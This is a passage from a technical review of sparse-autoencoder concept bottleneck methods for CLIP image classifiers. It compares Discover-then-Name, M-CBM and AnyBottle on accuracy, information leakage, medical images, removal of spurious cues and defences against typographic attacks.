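| Spheres | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Fence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 5.60 | | 2.50 |

With only these two classes, a lead of 3.1 gives "ball pit" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−3.1), or about 96%. Setting "spheres" to zero reduces the totals to 2.60 and 2.35 and the probability to about 56%, so the model's confidence depends mostly on the spheres.

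The sum describes the linear layer exactly, but the names are still guesses about what the features detect. In two photographs of junkyards, the strongest concept was "corrosion", followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, which matched the pictures. One junkyard explanation also included "toaster". Rao and colleagues attribute this to the corroded surface, but a user who saw only the list might think the photograph contained a toaster.

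### Accuracy and what it hides

Discover-then-Name is nearly as accurate as an ordinary linear classifier, or *linear probe*, on the same CLIP vectors:

| CLIP version | Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 (scenes) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Discover-then-Name | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
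| ViT-B/16 | Discover-then-Name | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | Linear probe | 83.9% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 87.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | Discover-then-Name | 83.6% | 55.6% | 98.1% | 86.0% |

This result is less impressive than it looks, because if the SAE reconstructs the image vectors well, a linear layer on its features can copy any linear probe, whatever the features mean. The layer only has to weight each feature by the probe's output for that feature's direction. The penalty on the weights is supposed to discourage this, but the researchers chose λ₂ from 0, 0.1 and 1 by validation accuracy, so some of the classifiers in the table may have no penalty.

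This is a form of *information leakage*, in which concept scores carry useful information unrelated to the concepts' names. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite earlier work in which random words served as concepts almost as well as sensible ones. Leakage is harder when each decision uses few concepts, so they compare models at the same Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they count the fewest concepts whose contributions, ignoring signs, make up at least 95% of the total, and then average the counts. In the ball pit example, "ball pit" needs two concepts, which cover 5.4 of its 5.6 points, and "playground" needs all three, so the NCC is 2.5.

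At an NCC of 5, Discover-then-Name gets much worse:

| Model | Birds (CUB), NCC 5 | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average for NCC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 46.7% | 57.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| M-CBM's original network | 76.7% | 76.2% | 76.2% |

With the ViT-B/16, it scores about 19 points lower on ImageNet than without this limit. Rao and colleagues had reported that very short explanations reduced accuracy only slightly, but they used a looser test, counting the concepts needed to reach 90% of an image's original score.

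M-CBM, a new method by De Santis and colleagues, trains an SAE on an ordinary image classifier and has GPT-4.1 name each feature. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for each named concept, and these labels train a new concept detector. The method uses the detector's outputs as concept scores instead of the feature's activations, because the name may not describe those activations accurately. Naming and labelling cost 16 cents per concept, or about $420 for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts.

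The comparison favours M-CBM because its original networks were already trained on the birds or on ImageNet, whereas Discover-then-Name used a general CLIP model. A fairer test would give both methods the same encoder. But M-CBM was also more accurate than random words on the bird photographs when each decision used three to five concepts. With ten or more, random words were about as accurate, so accuracy at that level is little evidence of whether the names matter.

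### Bottleneck models from 2025 and 2026

Later models have reached high accuracy, but few published comparisons control for leakage. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan et al. (2026) list ImageNet accuracies of 83.7% for HybridCBM (2025) and 81.6% for CBM-Suite (2026). Their own model reaches 73.9% using only a written caption of each image. The figures for the other models come from the papers that introduced them, and the models use different encoders, so the ranking may partly reflect encoder quality.

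*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) controls the number of concepts by allowing about 30 nonzero weights per class, but the ordinary classifier was still the most accurate on every dataset. A fixed vocabulary can also fail on specialised tasks. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a bottleneck built on CLIP identified 36.3% of birds without task-specific training, compared with 62.3% for CLIP itself, possibly because the bottleneck's vocabulary lacked the attributes that distinguish bird species.

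Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, choose a small set of SAE features for each task. They first train a "teacher", a small unreadable network, on the encoder's vectors. They then build up the readable classifier one concept at a time:

1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and record what they fail to explain as the residual R.
2. On the images with the largest residuals, find the patches that the teacher relies on and the readable classifier ignores.
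3. From the features active there, add the one with the highest ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖, where cⱼ lists the feature's activation on every image.

The final training hides a random number of the later concepts at each step, so the classifier learns to work with any number of the earlier ones. It can then stop adding concepts as soon as it is confident. The classifier needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

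| Task | Classes | Concepts chosen | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily distinguished ImageNet classes | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Vehicles and machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

On five of the six tasks, the method used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the whole dictionary. A person could check 34 names in an afternoon, but not several thousand. Much of the reduction doesn't depend on how the method selects concepts, though. Random selection needed 231 concepts on average and came within 2.1 points of the teacher, while the full method needed 145 and came within 0.4. Small tasks evidently don't need many concepts. Stammer and colleagues didn't test all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a short list would be harder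 to achieve.

The feature names still need checking. An automated agent named one feature "gas-station fuel nozzle", although several of the images that activated it seemed to show the handle of a chainsaw. The method also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, AnyBottle will look for a water feature, because that best explains the teacher's outputs.

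### Medical images

Doctors especially need model decisions they can read. *An X-ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal et al., 2024) applied SAEs to writing radiology reports. In classification, the bottleneck studies' results on skin lesion photographs show how badly a general dictionary can fit a medical task.

With about five concepts per decision, Discover-then-Name reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 42.5% with CLIP's ViT-B/16. M-CBM reached 70.1% using an SAE trained on a network that had learned from skin lesions, and that network scored 75.4% by itself. Stammer and colleagues also found that a general SAE left their readable classifier 12.4 points below the teacher, and adapting the SAE to the task reduced the gap to 2.2 points. A language model asked to propose concepts can suggest ones that a photograph can't show, such as "warm to the touch" for the skin lesions.

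In one case, M-CBM wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. This explains the mistake well, but it doesn't provide a way to correct new diagnoses, because the researchers already knew the answer when they chose which concept to remove. The same change might make the model miss a real carcinoma. Experts can also check a classifier's concepts before anyone uses it. For example, a dermatologist could question "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", one of AnyBottle's concepts for skin lesions.

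### Removing concepts by name

An edit is safe to apply to every image only if the cue it removes is misleading in general. Bhalla and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to test whether SpLiCE could remove one concept without damaging another. Setting "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, but its accuracy at classifying gender only from 97% to 96%. The edit was fairly selective but incomplete, presumably because other words still carried some information about glasses.

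The Waterbirds dataset is a harder test. In its training photographs, land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water, but the test photographs include many birds on the wrong background. The dataset therefore tests how a sparse classifier handles one kind of distribution shift.

Rao and colleagues used a version in which the training backgrounds always matched the birds. They trained a classifier on SAE features and kept only the five largest weights for each class. The concepts for land birds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and those for water birds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then deleted every concept that wasn't a bird, without retraining:

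| Test photographs | Before | Only bird concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% |

This is the best example here of readability being useful, because someone who had never seen a photograph of a bird on the wrong background could have made the edit just by reading ten names. A similar edit in SpLiCE, which removed words such as "forest" and "bamboo" from a trained classifier, raised accuracy on water birds on land from 48% to 60%.

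After Rao and colleagues' edit, the classifier is still 20 points more accurate on water birds pictured on water than on those pictured on land. The "gull" and "ducks" features may respond partly to water, because the SAE learned them from photographs where gulls and ducks were usually near water. Deleting a concept does not remove any part of it that the SAE has mixed into the features for other concepts.

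### Ablating a misleading cue inside CLIP

Joseph and colleagues edit CLIP's image encoder directly instead of a classifier trained on top of it. They choose features by activation rather than by name, selecting every feature at a given layer whose average activation is at least a threshold τ higher on photographs with the misleading cue than on photographs without it. They then ablate those features, and CLIP classifies test photographs by comparing them with text.

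In their CelebA test, the task is to classify gender and the misleading cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background. They divide the photographs into groups by class and cue, and focus on the group with the lowest accuracy. They chose τ on validation photographs in two ways. The strict version looks for the best overall and worst-group accuracy, while the relaxed version puts the worst group first and lets the others lose up to 4%. These are the best worst-group results:

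| Intervention | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Selected SAE features, strict | 81.11% | 24.61% |
| Selected SAE features, relaxed | 86.67% | 36.6% |
| Selected neurons, strict | 78.89% | 22.43% |
| Selected neurons, relaxed | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Random SAE features, relaxed | 78.89% | 22.59% |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA scores move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a worst group of 180 photographs, so the rise to 81.11% amounts to six more correct answers. That score is also the best of 58 combinations of layer and SAE, apparently chosen by test score, while the neuron score is the best of only 12, one per layer. Still, the effect probably isn't only luck, because all five SAEs at layer 7 led to five or six more correct answers, and ablating random features under the strict rule never changed the worst-group score.

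The relaxed CelebA result is much better, with 16 more correct answers in the worst group. Overall accuracy also rose, from 92.78% to 94.72%, so the other groups lost very little. Sparse features beat neurons by about six points, though some of that lead could come from the extra attempts.

The Waterbirds result is less convincing. The strict gain is about 14 of 642 photographs, and only one of the three kinds of SAE improved accuracy in the worst group. The paper's main table also combines gains from two different SAEs at layer 2, so a reader would think that one SAE had achieved both. One raised worst-group accuracy to 24.61% but left overall accuracy almost unchanged at 68.99%. The other raised overall accuracy to 71.95% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

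The relaxed result of 36.6% means CLIP classifies about 91 more photographs correctly, but guessing at random between the two possible answers would get 50%. CLIP still gets most of this group wrong after the edit, so the background problem is not solved.

The usual alternative is to train a classifier using labels for both the class and the misleading cue, for example by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. Joseph and colleagues don't compare their method with this approach. Published scores for it don't allow a direct comparison either, because in the common CelebA benchmark the classifier predicts hair colour and gender is the misleading cue, while Joseph and colleagues use the reverse task.

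Ablation doesn't reduce the need for labels. Joseph and colleagues need to know which training photographs contain the cue, and they need both class and cue labels on the validation photographs to measure worst-group accuracy. Unlike SAE-based fine-tuning, ablation leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so users can switch the edit off. A fair test would compare ablation with a small linear classifier trained on CLIP's unedited output using the same labels. If the classifier did much better, ablation would mainly be useful for identifying which features represent the cue. Rao and colleagues' edit has a clearer advantage over retraining, since it needs class labels but no background labels.

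### Text written on images

Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. If someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify it as a tiger. To prevent these *typographic attacks*, Joseph and colleagues added text to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and looked for last-layer features that were more active with the text than without it. They also included any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these, to catch text features that the first step missed. This gave 495 of the SAE's 49,152 features, or about 1%.

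They compared ablating these features with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method that inserts a learned token before each class name in CLIP's text prompt. The benchmarks, known by the name of the dataset, method or first author behind them, contain images with misleading text. These are the accuracies:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
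| SAE ablation | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues say in their introduction that their SAE method beats the state of the art. By itself, the method does so on only one of three benchmarks, by 0.01, and does worse on the other two. The claim holds only when the method is combined with Defense-Prefix. The combination ties on the first benchmark and gains 0.01 on the second and 0.05 on the third. The paper gives no error margins, so only the 0.05 gain looks large enough to matter. It would mean about 30% fewer errors than Defense-Prefix alone.

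The SAE ablation is still a good defence. It raises accuracy well above undefended CLIP on all three benchmarks, and it combines easily with Defense-Prefix because the ablation changes the image encoder while Defense-Prefix changes the text prompt. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. That figure doesn't cover tasks that depend on reading text, such as telling two medicine bottles apart by their labels, and an encoder without its text features would probably be worse at those.
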